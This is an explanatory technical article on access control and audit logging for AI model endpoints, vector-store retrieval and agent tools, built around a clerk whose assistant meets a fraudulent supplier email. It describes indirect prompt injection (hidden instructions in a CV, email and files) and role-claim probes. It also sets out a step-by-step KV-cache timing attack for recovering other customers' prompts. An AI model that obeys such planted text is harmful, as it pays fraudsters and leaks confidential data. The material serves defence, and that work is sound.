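# Access control and audit logging for AI systems: model endpoints, vector stores and agent tools

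## How a request reaches a model, a document store and a tool, and who is checked on the way

Access control determines who may do what with a computer system. Audit logging keeps records that let others later establish who did what, and under what permission. An organization that uses a language model needs both in three places: the model, the documents the model may draw on for a given person, and the tools through which the model acts. A single request from one employee can pass through all three.

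### Ana's request, hop by hop

Ana is an accounts clerk. She types into her firm's AI assistant: find out why invoice 4411 is unpaid, and pay it.

The assistant is an agent, a language model that chooses and calls tools in a loop to carry out a task. The model runs on another company's servers. The firm's software sends prompts to the model and receives its output through a model endpoint, which is a network address. The firm's invoices, contracts, supplier emails and personnel files are in a vector store. The store keeps an embedding of each text, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and a search returns the texts whose embeddings are closest to that of the question. Fetching documents this way and adding them to the model's prompt is called retrieval-augmented generation. The assistant also has tools to read records in the accounts system, send email and make payments.

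One of the supplier emails is fraudulent. Someone posing as the supplier behind invoice 4411 writes that the company has changed banks and asks for all open invoices to be paid into a new account.

A language model only produces text. When it "calls a tool", it emits structured text naming the tool and the arguments, and code called the harness carries out the call. The harness also holds the credentials and usually writes the record of the run. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) describes the model as proposing an action and the harness as setting the conditions under which the proposal changes anything outside. Many harnesses reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to external tools and data. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count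 of 177,436 agent tools added to public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026.

| Hop | What travels | Where a check can sit | What a record can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ana to the assistant | Her login and her words | Sign-in, plus a rule on who may use the assistant | Ana's identity, the session, the exact request |
| 2. Harness to model endpoint | The prompt and a list of available tools | A gateway in front of the endpoint | The calling application, the model version, prompt and output |
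| 3. Harness to vector store | A search query | A filter on what Ana may see | The person behind the query, the texts returned |
| 4. Retrieved texts into the prompt | The invoice, the contract, the fraudulent email | A label on each text giving its source | The texts in front of the model at each step |
| 5. Harness to accounts system | A request to read invoice 4411 | The harness and the accounts system | The record read, the rule that allowed it |
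| 6. Harness to payment service | An amount and a bank account | The harness, the tool's server and the payment service | The arguments, the decision, any human approval, the outcome |
| 7. Assistant to Ana | The answer | A limit on what the answer may disclose | The text Ana saw |

The middle hops repeat because, after each tool result, the harness sends the growing conversation back to the endpoint and the model proposes a next step. Ana's one-sentence request may therefore trigger half a dozen model calls. Hop 4 differs from the others because text arrives without anyone requesting access, so an ordinary permission check has nothing to act on. The fraudulent email enters at this hop. It is a reasonable search result, since it appears to come from the right supplier and concerns unpaid invoices, and Ana may well have the right to read it.

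### The terms for these checks

Much of the vocabulary of access control goes back to Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They described a wall around each object worth protecting, a door in the wall, and a guard at the door who demands a match between something the guard knows and something the visitor possesses. Engineers now call the guard's post an enforcement point, where software stops a request and checks it against policy before letting it proceed. They often evaluate the policy in a separate component, the decision point, which several enforcement points can consult.

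Each request comes from a principal, which is a person, organization, agent or service whose authority a system can represent, limit and record. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 glossary already linked access control to logging by calling the principal the "unit of accountability". Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization decides whether that principal may take this action on this resource now. Signing in at hop 1 authenticates Ana but does not establish whether she may pay invoice 4411. Similarly, an access token is a credential that states what its holder may do and at which service, but even a valid token might not permit a particular request.

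Three of the eight design principles in the 1975 paper bear directly on the assistant.

- **Complete mediation** requires a check on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder advised suspicion toward designs that save time by remembering an earlier yes, because the authority behind it may since have changed. A check when Ana opens the assistant therefore cannot stand in for one at hop 6.
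- **Least privilege** gives each principal only the access its current task needs. It limits the damage from a mistake, and it also shortens the list of programs to examine when someone suspects misuse. Ana's question calls for no personnel files and no outgoing email.
- **Fail-safe defaults** make refusal the starting position, with rules that grant access. A mistake in such a rule tends to refuse someone, who complains. A mistake in a rule that forbids tends to let someone in, and nobody may notice.

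Policies come in two common forms. Role-based access control grants permissions by a user's job. In Saltzer and Schroeder's airline example, a reservation agent may book and cancel for named people, and a boarding agent may do the same and also print the passenger list. Attribute-based access control uses properties of the user, the resource and the context, so a firm could let a clerk pay an invoice only if the amount is below a limit and the payee's bank details have not changed within the past month. Surapani and colleagues find roles too coarse for decisions about single tool calls. Attributes allow finer decisions, but they are only as reliable as their source. If a rule requires the account to belong to the supplier, and the harness gets that information from the model, which got it from the email, the fraudster controls the result of the check.

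In a review of 89 sources on agent authorization, Surapani and colleagues sort the principals into five layers. Layer 0 is the human user, here Ana, who is the source of legitimate authority. Layer 1 is the operator, the firm that configured the assistant, chose its tools and supplied its credentials. Layer 2 is the orchestrator, the agent that interprets the request and plans the work. Layer 3 is any sub-agents the orchestrator starts, perhaps one that handles only payments. Layer 4 is the tool endpoints: the vector store, the accounts system, the mail server and the payment service. An action needs permission from both Ana and the firm, because Ana can ask for something the firm forbids, and the firm can own a tool that Ana may not use.

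The person who wrote the fraudulent email has no authority in any of the five, but the email's text enters through Layer 4. Surapani and colleagues therefore keep two maps of a system, one showing who passed authority to whom and the other showing where each piece of content came from. A payment to the fraudster can look normal on the first map, since it runs from Ana through the assistant to the payment service. Only the second map shows that the account number came from an unverified email.

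### The confused deputy

Programs that hold authority from more than one source are prone to a failure that Hardy (1988) described from experience in *The Confused Deputy*. About eleven years earlier, at the time-sharing company Tymshare, a compiler had a licence to write files in the system directory where it was stored, so that it could collect usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had a licence to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing data.

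The compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it, and the operating system applied its rule correctly. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's "authority stemming from two sources", the user who ran it and the licence. The compiler had no way to indicate which one it was relying on for a given write. Tymshare first added a system call for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and carry the right to use it. With capabilities, a user who cannot write to the billing file has no reference to it to give the compiler, and so cannot trick the compiler into writing there.

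Ana's assistant is in the same position as Hardy's compiler. It acts on her request with the firm's payment credential, and the fraudster's account number corresponds to the file name. Surapani and colleagues describe almost the same sequence. A user authorizes an agent to summarize invoices in an inbox, and a message in the inbox contains a payment request. The orchestrator hands the job to a finance sub-agent without passing on the read-only limit, and the payment service receives a valid credential and pays. Unlike Hardy's user, who had to run the compiler, the fraudster who wrote the email never uses the assistant.

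### What changes when a model chooses the action

In a conventional payments program, a programmer decides in advance what the Pay button does, and the program checks permission on that one route. In an agent, the model picks each call at run time from the tools the harness offers, so permission given at the start of a task covers a sequence of actions that nobody has yet seen. Surapani and colleagues conclude that a system should treat the model's choice as a proposal for an enforcement point to check, never as authorization.

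An attacker can steer the model's choice through prompt injection, which means placing instructions in content that the model reads and then follows. In the direct form, the attacker types the instructions into the system. In the indirect form, the attacker puts them in something the system later processes. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C (2025) for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve it. SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command, can be properly fixed because a database can keep commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text so far, including both Ana's words and the supplier's. David C therefore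 calls models "inherently confusable" deputies and says an organization can reduce and contain the risk but may never eliminate it.

How often the attack works depends heavily on the model. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in files, file names and terminal output that agents came across during 40 realistic computing tasks. They counted an attack as successful only if the planted text changed what the agent did or decided. The average success rate across 19 models was 19.6%, and rates for individual models ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%. The average is a poor guide to a system a firm would buy today, because the 19 include GPT-3.5-Turbo and a three-billion-parameter Llama alongside much newer models. The best recent figures are far lower. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic's own testing of Claude Opus 5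 recorded no successful attack in 129 browser scenarios. On a broader test from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against the earlier Opus 4.8.

A two percent error rate would be fine for summaries but is riskier for payments, because a sender whose email fails can send another at almost no cost. Fraudsters have begun to try this. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign of false invoices for around $88,000, sent mostly to financial controllers, that Sublime Security observed on October 22, 2026. A human reader saw an ordinary fraudulent invoice with a discount about to expire, but the messages also contained invisible text aimed at any agent that reads email.

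Even a model that resists planted commands would not fully protect Ana, because the email in her firm's store can also mislead it with a false statement of fact. The model might ignore every instruction in the email but still accept that the supplier has changed banks, and then pay the invoice as Ana asked, with the wrong account number. Ana is allowed to pay the invoice and the assistant is allowed to use the payment tool, but the account number passed to the tool is wrong.

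David C relays a rule from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Applied strictly, the rule would stop the fraud, but it would also stop the assistant from paying any invoice it had read, since invoices come from suppliers too. A workable version has to take the bank details from a source the supplier's text cannot alter, such as a verified supplier register, or have a person review the change.

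The last difference is that the credential at hop 6 often belongs neither to Ana nor to the model. Typically the firm has created a service account for the assistant, and the assistant makes everyone's payments under that one identity. The payment service can authenticate the caller but can't tell whether the request came from Ana, a colleague or the fraudster. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the identity company Strata in which only 28% of organizations could trace their agents' actions to a responsible human in all their environments.

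### Debugging traces and audit logs

Most agent software already keeps some record of its runs. A developer who opens the trace of Ana's run might find that the payment tool ran, took 400 milliseconds and reported success, which helps with diagnosing a slow or broken tool. If the real supplier calls a month later to ask where its money is, the firm also needs to know on whose authority the payment went out, which rule allowed it, where the account number came from, and whether anyone has edited the record since.

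*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes debugging logs from audit records by their purpose. A debugging log is loosely structured text for developers, and each programmer decides whether their code emits it. An audit record is evidence for someone who must reach a judgment, so it needs a fixed structure, no gaps, and protection that makes tampering evident. The paper criticizes current practice for mostly just tagging debugging logs for compliance. *Auditable Agents* (2026) likewise finds that observability tools, which monitor running software, address neither who was responsible for an action nor whether the record of it is intact.

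Public descriptions of agent systems also cover monitoring more often than intervention. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 papers, manuals and other documents and found that 37 clearly showed monitoring traces. Only 6 made clear where in a task a person or a policy could intervene before an action took effect, and only one showed how an affected person could challenge the result. They chose documents rich in technical detail but could not see undisclosed controls, so the counts may understate the controls that builders use.

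*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes auditability a principle for agents, meaning that authorized parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's actions both during a run and afterwards. Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that reliable evidence of a breach could replace elaborate prevention in computers. Unlike someone who forces open a filing cabinet, a clever intruder in a computer can undo both the damage and the record of it. Ana's assistant is exposed to this risk because the harness that sends the payment usually also writes the log.

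## Controlling who can call a model

At hop 2, Ana's question leaves the firm and reaches the model provider, which has no record of her. The provider has to decide from a single network request whether to run the model and whom to bill. That request carries a credential alongside the prompt, and the provider checks the credential before running the model.

### API keys and short-lived credentials

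The usual credential is an API key, a long random string that a customer creates once and pastes into its software. The provider uses the key to look up the customer's account, but can't tell from the key alone whether the sender is the customer's software or a thief with a copy. The key works until somebody deletes it.

A workload credential is a token signed by an identity service on the platform that runs a program, such as a cloud service. The platform started the program, so it can identify it. The token names the program, the service that should accept it and an expiry time, often within the hour. It proves that a trusted platform recently identified this particular program. It still doesn't identify Ana, so the harness has to pass her identity along separately.

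Keys leak because people copy them into source code, configuration files and chat messages. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* counts 1,275,105 leaked credentials for AI services in 2025, up 81% in a year, including 113,000 keys for the Chinese provider DeepSeek. GitGuardian sells leak detection, and a raw count overstates the number of working keys. Of the 24,008 secrets it found in MCP configuration files, it confirmed 2,117 as valid. GitGuardian partly blames setup guides that tell developers to paste keys into those files. Tokens also leak, through error logs and malware, but a copied token soon expires, although an intruder who controls the machine can request new ones.

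A provider can cancel a key almost at once, but someone must first notice the leak and find every program that will break, which often doesn't happen. When GitGuardian retested credentials of all kinds that had been valid in 2022, over 64% still worked in January 2026. A signed token can be slower to cancel, since a server that checks only the signature and expiry time will accept it until that time. But a stolen token then expires on schedule even if nobody notices the theft. Cloud Security Alliance's *Token Sprawl in the Age of AI* recommends short-lived tokens with automatic renewal, a named owner for every AI identity, and advance approval for automatic revocation when there is strong evidence of a leak.

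### What thieves do with keys

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group it calls Storm-2139. Its members scraped leaked customer credentials from public sources and used them to enter accounts at AI services. They altered what the services would do and resold access, with instructions for making nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a Virginia federal court in December 2024 and won an order that let it seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025 it named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. According to an unconfirmed tip emailed to Microsoft's lawyers, one proxy had over 3,500 users.

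These are one party's allegations in a lawsuit. If they are true, authentication worked as designed, because the keys were genuine and belonged to paying customers. The trade has continued after the lawsuit. Lenhard (2026), in *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network*, refers to a "relay market" that resells access to American models at a steep discount, using stolen keys and accounts registered in bulk.

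### A request passes through a gateway

A harness that holds the provider's key can do everything the key allows. To avoid this, a firm can put a gateway between its programs and the provider. Only the gateway holds the key, and each program sends its requests there using its own short-lived token. Ana's request goes through five steps.

1. **Identity.** The gateway checks the harness's token and a signed statement that Ana is the person at the keyboard. If either fails, the request stops.
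2. **Permitted models.** The gateway looks up which models the assistant may use, and which companies may host them. The host matters because it receives the prompt. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that attackers stole prompts from three hosting companies. OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many such hosts, then removed 125 endpoints from the list it offers to customers who want no prompts retained.
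3. **Spending and rate limits.** The gateway caps requests per minute and money per day. It can't know a call's price in advance, because the provider also charges for the answer, but it can compute a maximum. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* gives a price for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. A 20,000-token prompt with a 2,000-token limit on the answer therefore costs at most 30 cents. The gateway reserves that sum and corrects it afterwards. Without the reservation, a hundred simultaneous requests could each find the budget intact and together overrun it.
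4. **Allowed features.** Many endpoints also offer web search, code execution or file storage on the provider's side. The gateway refuses any the assistant doesn't need. A web search, for instance, could carry invoice details out of the firm.
5. **Log entry.** The gateway records Ana, the assistant, the model version, the decision and the cost. It records refusals as well, since a run of them may be the first sign of a stolen token.

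The gateway then attaches the provider's key and forwards the request. The harness can bypass the gateway if a developer has left an old provider key in it, so the firm has to delete such keys and block other network routes to the provider. The gateway also stores the firm's most valuable keys in one place, which makes it a target.

The prompt containing the fraudulent supplier email passes all five steps because Ana is a real user, she is allowed to use the model, and the budget has money left.

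### Permissions that one key often bundles

A provider account can be used to run the model (inference), fine-tune it and read uploaded files, and a single key often grants all of these permissions. Anyone who can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the firm's own examples, can change how the assistant behaves for everyone, and the new model may repeat text from those examples. Permission to read uploaded files can expose documents that the key's holder could not open in the firm's own systems.

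Log access may reveal the most, despite looking harmless, because the logs can hold every prompt from every department. The right to manage keys matters most, because its holder can create a second key with any permission, and that key will still work after the firm revokes the first.

For Ana's firm, a least-privilege split could look like this.

| Principal | Inference | Fine-tuning | Uploaded files | Logs | Keys |
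|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant, acting for Ana | Approved model, within budget | No | Files for the current task | No | No |
| Training job | Its own test model | Yes, on an approved dataset | That dataset | No | No |
| Developer on call | Test project only | No | No | Timings and errors, no prompt text | No |
| Auditor | No | No | No | Read only | No |
| Key administrator | No | No | No | No | Yes, with a colleague's approval |

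The last row requires a colleague's approval because an administrator acting alone could issue a key that overrides the rules in the other rows.

### Self-hosted models open to the internet

A firm that runs a model on its own hardware has no provider to check callers, so it must add the check itself. Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, accepts connections only from its own machine by default, and its local interface requires no login. Changing one setting opens it to the internet. Docker, a system for packaging software, can also open Ollama's port, and a common Linux firewall tool won't block the traffic because Docker routes it around the firewall's rules.

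SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the scanning company Censys, found 175,108 exposed Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. Many were brief experiments, with 36% appearing in only one observation. A core of about 23,000 hosts produced most of the activity. Over 48% advertised tool calling, so a stranger who reaches one may be able to do more than generate text at the owner's expense.

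*Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a scan by the security company Rapid7 on November 10, 2026, found signs of outside access on 4,209 of 7,675 open servers, or 54.8%. The smaller total comes from a single scan, so it doesn't show that exposure has fallen. The signs were entries in the servers' model lists, such as models loaded from bare internet addresses. On 55 servers, the entries contained encoded file paths, some pointing to password files. These paths show what the intruders were looking for, but don't establish whether they obtained it. Servers with clean lists may also have been accessed, since an intruder can delete entries.

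Lenhard's company, the fraud-detection firm Vectoral, set up 14 decoys that imitated misconfigured model servers and gateways. The first malicious request arrived within five hours. Over four weeks the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses, but only about 6% of the addresses sent a request for a model to generate anything. Most of the traffic consisted of requests for model lists and version numbers, which show what a server is running. A firm that looks only for unexpected generated text would miss nearly all of this traffic.

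### What a shared cache reveals

Even an authenticated caller may learn something about other customers, because providers save money by reusing computation across customers. Before a model generates its first word, it computes numbers for every token in the prompt. Servers can store these numbers in a key-value cache (the keys are unrelated to API keys). When a later prompt starts with exactly the same tokens, the server reuses the stored numbers and responds faster.

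An attacker can measure this difference in response time. Suppose another customer has just sent a standard letter followed by an eight-digit account number. The attacker sends the same letter with a guess at the first digit. A fast reply suggests that the guess is right, and the attacker moves on to the second digit. If each digit is its own token, 80 guesses are enough, whereas guessing the whole number at once could take 100 million. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) showed that this kind of search could recover companies' hidden instructions to their models and other users' requests.

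Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. They sent prompts of 5,000 random letters from one account, then sent prompts with the same first 95% from another and compared the response times with those for fresh random prompts. They detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared the cache among all customers. An OpenAI embedding model shared its cache this way, while the OpenAI chat model they tested shared its cache only within an organization. The tests detected sharing but did not recover anyone's text. At least five providers made changes after the team disclosed the results, so the counts describe the services as they were in 2024.

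How much an attacker could recover depends on the model. Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, ran published attacks against their own server. One attack, which searched 467 candidates for the next token, succeeded on 92.4% of targets with a 14-billion-parameter model but only 6.2% with a 1.8-billion-parameter model. Larger models take longer to process a prompt, so a cache hit saves more time and is easier to detect. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) cites a 100% success rate for earlier attacks, which suggests that results also depend heavily on the setup. Timing measurements would probably be noisier against a busy commercial service reached over the internet.

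*Governing the KV Cache* traces the leak to a missing access check. The server looks up stored work by the text of a request without checking who sent it. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation would require that check. The simplest fix is to give each customer a separate cache. In Yan and Zhang's tests, isolation cut the attacks' success rate to 1% or less. It also raised the median wait for the first token by 44–46% on the largest model, because the server had to repeat work it could have shared. On an 8-billion-parameter model under heavy load, a server with a shared cache handled about 1.6 times as many requests as one with isolated caches.

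Yan and Zhang propose keeping the shared cache and hiding the time difference between cached and uncached replies only when someone appears to be guessing. They rely on a lower bound from information theory: if a secret holds *H* bits of uncertainty and one reply reveals at most *C* bits, an attacker needs at least *H/C* guesses to recover it reliably. Eight random digits hold about 26.6 bits, so recovering them reliably from yes-or-no replies takes at least 27 guesses. Their system, Mirage, watches for many different continuations of the same opening and then delays replies until they look uncached. The attacks succeeded at most 0.4% of the time. Honest customers also get slower replies if they use the same opening while someone else is attacking it. A single honest request took about 150 milliseconds normally and 418 during an attack.

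### Access that depends on who the customer is

Some providers also reserve their most capable models for customers they have vetted. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and says that over 40 other organizations that maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities and that defenders needed a head start. It expected such capabilities to spread soon (quoted in Willison, 2026), so the restriction could only delay wider access to them.

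In June Anthropic released a successor as two products built on the same model. It put Claude Fable 5 on general sale with safeguards and limited Claude Mythos 5, which has some of those safeguards lifted, to a small vetted group. That month the company was also adding about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to the program, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

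OpenAI relies more on verifying applicants. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program, which requires individuals to pass a government ID check. Since September 1, 2026, they must also sign in with a passkey, a login credential that replaces a password and here depends on a hardware device. Members who don't comply revert to ordinary access.

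The main argument for these programs is that models can write attacks faster than many organizations install patches. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Mythos needed 31 minutes to write an attack on an already disclosed flaw in the Windows kernel. At that pace, organizations that take weeks to install a patch are exposed for nearly all of that time. Verification also lets the provider hold a known person responsible and close their account.

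Critics can fairly question who gets chosen. A small hospital may run the same vulnerable software as a launch partner, and in June Anthropic had no clear timeline for a standard way to apply. SecurityBrief US reports that OpenAI considers it neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves, which amounts to an objection to hand-picked lists. Filters for customers outside the vetted group also sometimes block harmless work, though Anthropic expected them to trigger in under 5% of sessions. Forrester raises a privacy concern because monitored traffic must be retained and may be visible to the government.

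Unauthorized users may also get around the restriction. VKTR ran a headline that an unauthorized group had reportedly accessed Anthropic's restricted model within days of its launch. Vetting establishes who a customer was when it applied, but every later request depends on a credential. A passkey protects a researcher's login, but if a vetted company's software uses a long-lived API key, anyone who steals the key gets the company's access.

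## Enforcing document permissions in vector search

At hop 3, the harness sends a search query to the vector store, and the returned texts go into the prompt. Ana may read invoices, supplier contracts and the emails about them, but not the personnel files in the same store. A similarity search ignores these permissions unless a permission check is added. Where the check is added affects how much can leak and how many of the documents Ana may read the search misses.

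### How the store finds similar texts

Indexing software splits each document into chunks, typically a few hundred words long, and computes an embedding for each one. Nearest-neighbor search then finds the *k* chunks whose embeddings are closest to the question's embedding. Measuring the distance to every chunk always finds the closest ones, but the work grows with the collection, so large stores use an index that returns approximate results.

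One of the most widely used indexes is a graph called HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world). It links each vector to a small number of similar ones, commonly 16, and arranges the links in layers. The top layer has a few vectors joined by long links, and the bottom layer has all of them joined by short ones. A search starts at the top, keeps moving to a linked vector that is closer to the question, and drops a layer when no neighbor is closer. On the bottom layer, it keeps a list of the best candidates so far, follows their links, replaces worse candidates with better ones, and returns the nearest *k*. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, put the usual length of that list at five to ten times *k*. A search for ten chunks therefore usually holds 50 to 100 candidates, even in a collection of millions.

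### Why relevance is not permission

Suppose Ana asks why the colleague who used to handle this supplier stopped answering emails. The closest text in the store could be a disciplinary note about that colleague. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, call this the relevance-authorization gap, and they write down the condition that closes it. For a question *q*, a user *u* and a collection *D*, a secure search returns only

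{ *d* ∈ *D* : relevance(*q*, *d*) > θ and *P*(*u*, *d*) = permit }

where θ is a minimum relevance score and *P* is the access policy. A document must pass both tests, and a high relevance score is no evidence that the user may read it.

With a fixed threshold, a system can apply the two tests in either order and get the same set. Most searches return the top *k* instead, so the order matters. If the store ranks only the chunks Ana may read, she gets the ten nearest of them. If it takes the ten nearest chunks overall and then removes those she may not read, she could be left with two or none, even though the invoices ranked eleventh to twentieth would have answered her question.

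*Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) argues against relying on a prompt that tells the model not to reveal anything confidential, because the instruction doesn't enforce permissions and the model already has the retrieved text. Some developers use this approach instead of filtering the search by permission.

### What a permission check stops

Arceo and Narsing, of the software company Red Hat, tested the condition on OGX, an open-source server for agents. They invented three tenants (groups that share a system but must not see each other's data): finance, engineering and legal. Each had 100 documents, with some overlap in topic between tenants. In 300 probes, a user from one tenant asked for another tenant's documents. A probe counted as a leak if the search returned any chunk the user had no right to see. Without a permission check, 98–100% of probes leaked, compared with none when the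 check was in place.

They also ran 90 prompt-injection probes, in which the user did things such as claim another role or invoke a debug mode. Without the check, 80% of these leaked forbidden text when the client ran the agent's loop and 62% did when the server ran it. The injected wording contributed little, since plain questions had leaked even more often and the search returned the forbidden text because it was relevant. With the check, no injection probe leaked. The server took the user's identity from the access token, so nothing typed into the question could change it. Letting the model fill in the filter itself, for example by passing "department: accounts" as a tool argument, would remove this protection.

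The paper's assumptions almost guarantee the zeros. It assumes, among other things, that the login service maps each token to the right tenant, that ownership labels never change, and that the store applies its filters correctly. The test used a mock login service and 300 tidy documents, so it shows that the implementation had no obvious security hole, but not that it would be safe for a firm with years of badly labeled folders.

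The permission check added about 19 milliseconds, including 14 for a round trip to the login service. Users would not notice the delay, because the model took three to seven seconds to answer. A client that checked permissions itself also leaked nothing in the test, but only because it called the checked endpoint. An intruder who controls the client can call the unchecked one. Running the whole agent loop on the server prevents this, but it added about three seconds per request in these tests, and under heavy load the server handled roughly half as many requests.

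### Filtering after the search

The easiest check to build runs the search as usual and then drops any results the user may not read. OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization*, the documentation of an open-source permission service, describes two ways to do this. The software can check each result with the service in turn, or it can fetch the full list of documents the user may read and keep only the results on that list. In both cases the search index doesn't need to store permissions, and the firm maintains them in one place.

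Filtering candidates by permission after the search may leave too few results. Suppose a user is allowed to read 1% of the documents, and permission is independent of similarity. On average, *n* candidates then include *n*/100 readable ones, so ten readable results require about 1,000 candidates. But a search that fetches exactly 1,000 will find fewer than ten readable documents about 46% of the time. A 95% chance of finding at least ten requires about 1,570 candidates.

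The HNSW search has to widen to match. Han and colleagues define an inflation factor, which is the number of vectors in the index divided by the number the user's role may read, rounded up. For Ana it is 100. Both *k* and the candidate list grow by that factor, so her list goes from 50–100 entries to 5,000–10,000. They model the work of a search as *a* log(index size) + *b* × (list length) + *c*, so the middle term, the work on the bottom layer, grows a hundredfold.

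The independence assumption is usually false. Ana mostly asks about invoices. Accounts documents resemble each other and she can read many of them, so 1,000 chunks is more than her everyday questions need. For a question that touches on salaries, 1,000 may be too few, because the nearest thousand chunks might all be personnel files she can't read.

Arceo and Narsing tested a candidate list of fixed size in sqlite-vec, a store that cannot filter during the search. They fetched five times as many candidates as they needed and measured Recall@5, the share of the relevant readable chunks that appear in the top five results.

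| Chunks in the store | Recall@5 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 |
| 50,000 | 0.002 |

Recall fell in exact proportion to the growth of the collection, but nothing leaked at any size. Ana's assistant would fail to find her invoices, with no error message to explain why.

*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), which tests permission checks on agents' stored memories, found no such loss. Filtering after the search recovered exactly as much as checking permission before ranking. But each test history contained only eight distracting items, and the filter looked at the top 20, so forbidden items could never push the readable ones out of the results it checked. The two results are consistent, because filtering after the search works as long as enough readable chunks are among the results being filtered. A firm can check this by counting how often fewer than *k*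 chunks survive.

A permission check can improve the answers compared with having no check. In the memory tests, checking permissions before ranking raised Recall@5 by 0.298 over unrestricted search, because forbidden items no longer took up places in the top five.

### Filtering during the search

A store can also apply the permission condition as part of the search, which database engineers call predicate pushdown. Each chunk carries a label, such as the roles that may read it, and only chunks with a matching label can enter the results. Arceo and Narsing recommend stores that support this, such as pgvector, Qdrant and Milvus, and state that these stores keep Recall@5 at 1.000 at every size.

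Permissions are hard to enforce during an HNSW search. If the search follows only links to readable vectors, it soon runs out of links to follow. With 16 links per vector and 1% of vectors readable, a vector has on average 0.16 readable neighbors. If the search follows every link but keeps only readable vectors, it spends most of its time on vectors it will discard. Specialized indexes such as ACORN give each vector a longer list of neighbors, so the readable part of the graph stays connected.

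Row-level security, a feature of databases such as PostgreSQL, attaches the permission condition to a table. The database then applies it to every query on that table, even if the programmer forgot about permissions. This comes close to Saltzer and Schroeder's complete mediation. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 studies on protecting retrieval systems, reports one test in which row-level security cut leakage between tenants from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. The starting rate amounts to two queries, so the test is weak evidence of the size of the effect.

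Row-level security keeps forbidden rows from leaving the database, but it doesn't necessarily improve the search itself. *HoneyBee* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2025) uses row-level security on pgvector as its example of filtering after the search, which leads to slow queries and poor recall when permissions are selective. Yet Arceo and Narsing list pgvector among their recommended stores. A firm choosing a store should therefore test recall with the permissions of a user who can read very few documents, rather than rely on the word "pushdown" in the product's description.

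### Separate and overlapping indexes

Another option is to build one index per role, containing only what that role may read. Searches are fast and need no filter. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates physical separation as the strongest isolation, suited to the most sensitive classes of document. But a chunk that five roles may read has to be stored five times. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, one index per role took 27 times the storage of a single shared index. Building one index per user or per combination of roles increased storage more than fiftyfold, with less than a twofold gain in speed.

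HoneyBee, a system built by Zhong and colleagues, compromises by dividing the collection into partitions that may overlap and building an index for each. Its planner minimizes the average search time per user while keeping total storage below a chosen multiple of the original and average recall above a chosen level. Finding the best division is computationally intractable at scale, so HoneyBee uses a greedy algorithm to find a good one. In Ana's firm, it might put invoices and contracts together because clerks and managers read both, and copy the price lists into both that partition and the sales team's. A lookup table lists which partitions to search for each combination of roles. HoneyBee was up to 6 times faster than row-level security, with 1.4 times the storage.

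Han and colleagues' system, VEDA, first groups chunks that exactly the same set of roles may read. It then either copies a group into another partition or merges two groups. Copying uses extra storage but keeps out chunks that the partition's readers may not see, while merging uses no extra storage but mixes readable and unreadable chunks. At query time, VEDA searches the fully readable partitions first. It widens the search in a mixed partition only if that partition's candidates are closer to the query than the *k*th best result so far.

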